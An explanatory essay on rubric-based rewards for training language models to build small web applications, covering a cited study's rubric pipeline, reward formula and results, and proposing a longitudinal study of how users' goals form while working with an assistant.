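A *rubric* is a list of separate requirements for judging a piece of work. Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks, where there is no single correct answer to check. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, did this for small web applications. A language model turned each request into a rubric in five steps:

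1. Expand the request, and settle important open choices with simple defaults that a judge can test.
2. List the requirements.
3. Group them into parts of the application that a user would notice.
4. Split each part into items that can fail separately.
5. Remove duplicates and anything the expanded request doesn't support.

The model in training then wrote eight applications for each request. Another language model read the code, without running it, and reported which items failed and how badly. An application scored 0 if its format or source code was invalid, and 0.1 if the code was valid but the judge thought it wouldn't run. Otherwise

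reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *P*)

where *P* is the sum of the penalties below, capped just under 1.

| What fails | Missing entirely | Present but unusable | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| A rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A visual effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Suppose somebody asks for a day-trip planner. One attempt has no way to remove a sight, for a penalty of 0.35, and gets the total cost badly wrong, for another 0.12. Its reward is

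0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.47) = 0.624

Training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In the attempts with below-average rewards, it put up to three times as much weight on the code the judge blamed for a fault.

On a separate benchmark of web applications, the trained model passed 41.25% of the time, up from 26.85% before this training. A reward given only when every item passed brought almost no improvement (27.00%), while a graded reward, which gives partial credit, reached 33.00% without the extra weighting. The benchmark used its own scoring procedure, so the gains didn't come only from the model learning to score well with the judge used in training.

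The rubric stays the same for all attempts at a request, so that no attempt scores higher just because its rubric was easier. But when the user's goal is unformed, the first step settles the most interesting choices by default. If the request doesn't say whether the planner should arrange the day by time or by neighbourhood, the pipeline may pick one before anybody has seen either. Jin and colleagues suggest refining the criteria in future as the model improves, which is different from refining them as the user learns what she wants.

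An assistant could use a rubric more flexibly by keeping some items fixed, such as a working remove button, and marking the rest as provisional. When the user revised a provisional item, the assistant could rescore earlier drafts against the new version. An abandoned draft might then score highest, if the judge's scores reflected the change.

### What a better study would record

To study goals that form during the work, researchers would need people with projects of their own, and would have to follow them for longer than one conversation. For designers making logos, they could record the following:

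| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The goal in the designer's own words, which parts are firm, and which she hasn't decided |
| During the work | Her goal at several set times, every option the assistant shows and in what order, and each direction she drops and why |
| On the last day | Her satisfaction, and how well the logo fits her first request |
| Three months later | Whether she still endorses the logo and the way the assistant helped her reach it |

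The abandoned directions matter because researchers can't tell from the final logo alone what the designer gave up. Another designer could finish one of them to the same standard, and the researchers could include it in the three-month follow-up. If she then prefers the abandoned loaf logo to her letter logo, her satisfaction on the last day was a poor measure of success.

Randomising the order of the options would help researchers measure the assistant's influence. Asking designers about their goals can also influence those goals, since a designer who has just written "I want a loaf" may feel committed to it. The researchers could ask a random half of the designers only at the start and the end, and check whether their goals develop differently from the others'.

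Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that after three months, 60% of designers who used one assistant still endorse their logo, compared with 50% of those who used another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 390 replies for each assistant. If a third of the designers didn't reply, they would have to recruit about 580 designers for each. The CollabLLM and *DiscoverLLM* studies with real people were much smaller.
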